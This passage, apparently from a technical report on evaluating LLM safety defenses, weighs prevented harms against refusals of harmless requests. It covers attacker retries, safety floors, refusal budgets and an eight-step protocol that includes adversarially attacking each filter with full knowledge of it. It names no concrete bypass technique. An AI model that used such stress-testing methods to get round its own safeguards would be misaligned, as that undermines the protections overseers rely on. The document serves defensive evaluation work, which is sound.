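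The same reasoning gives a threshold for a filter that estimates the probability of harm. If a harmful request always succeeds unless the filter blocks it, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever that probability is above R / (H + R). With H equal to 900 refusals, the cutoff is 1 in 901, or about 0.11%. A filter whose flags are right only 2.4% of the time, as in the earlier million-request example, could therefore be worth using.

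The strict defense has less of an advantage when attackers can retry. Suppose the 100 harmful requests come from 10 attackers who each make ten independent attempts at one goal, and a second success does no further harm. About 6.5 attackers would get past the strict defense and 9.7 past the lenient one. The strict defense would then prevent only about 3 more harms per million requests than the lenient one, so each harm prevented would have to outweigh roughly 5,600 refusals for the strict defense to be worth using.

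### Harms that are hard to price

For the worst harms, nobody can give a reliable value for H. Estimates of the harm from helping someone build a biological weapon could differ by a factor of a million, and the choice of defense would then depend almost entirely on the guess. If H is large enough, refusing everything minimizes the total loss.

A company can avoid assigning weights to these harms by setting a limit first. With a safety floor, it considers only defenses below a certain attack success rate and picks the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests. With a refusal budget, it considers only defenses that refuse few enough harmless requests and picks the safest. In the example, the company would choose the strict defense under a safety floor of 15% attack success and the lenient one under a refusal budget of 1%. Anthropic used a kind of refusal budget when it set its newer classifiers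 to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A company could also use a safety floor for weapons and compare defenses by expected cost for less serious harms, such as insults.

A company that chooses the strict defense to meet its safety floor still accepts 900 refusals for each attack it prevents. Calculating this ratio after choosing a defense can show whether the floor is reasonable.

When limits are fixed, a small difference can also decide whether a defense meets them. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Llama Guard 3 with both checks refused 33% of one selection of harmless prompts and 35.5% of another, so it would meet a 35% limit on the first but not the second. Some combinations of limits may be impossible to meet. Across the two models, none of the 30 filter configurations in the main experiment reduced attack success to 40% while refusing less than 70% of harmless prompts. A company that needed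 to meet both limits would have to add another kind of safeguard, such as checking users' identities, or not offer the feature.

### A protocol for comparing defenses

A company or outside tester with access to the undefended model could compare defenses as follows.

1. **Set the limits before testing.** Write down the safety floor or refusal budget for each type of harm, and a plausible range for p, H and R.
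2. **Collect several kinds of harmless requests.** Use a random sample of ordinary traffic, long documents, and difficult requests from the professions most likely to trigger the filter. Report each separately. Choose thresholds on one half of each set and measure the results on the other. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, the half used for measurement needs at least 3,000 ordinary requests, even if the filter flags none.
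3. **Run the undefended model twice.** The first run provides the baseline, and the second shows how many answers change by chance.
4. **Test each defense at many settings.** For a filter, calculate the whole curve from its scores and the undefended answers, then check a few thresholds with live runs. For a rewriter, run the model again at each setting and grade the answers against the user's original request.
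5. **Attack each defense separately.** Give attackers full knowledge of the defense and the same number of attempts against each one. Use at least two kinds of attack, count a goal as reached if any attempt produces a harmful answer, and have people check a sample of those answers.
6. **Test the complete system.** Run any stack in its final order, and record the delay, the extra model calls and the total price.
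7. **Plot the results with their uncertainty.** Show the undefended model and the 95% intervals. Keep a defense that looks dominated if the difference could easily be due to chance.
8. **Apply the limits, then choose.** Use the pessimistic end of each interval to decide whether a defense meets a limit. Among those that do, compare expected costs across the range from step 1, and publish how many refusals one attack would have to outweigh for the runner-up to be the better choice.
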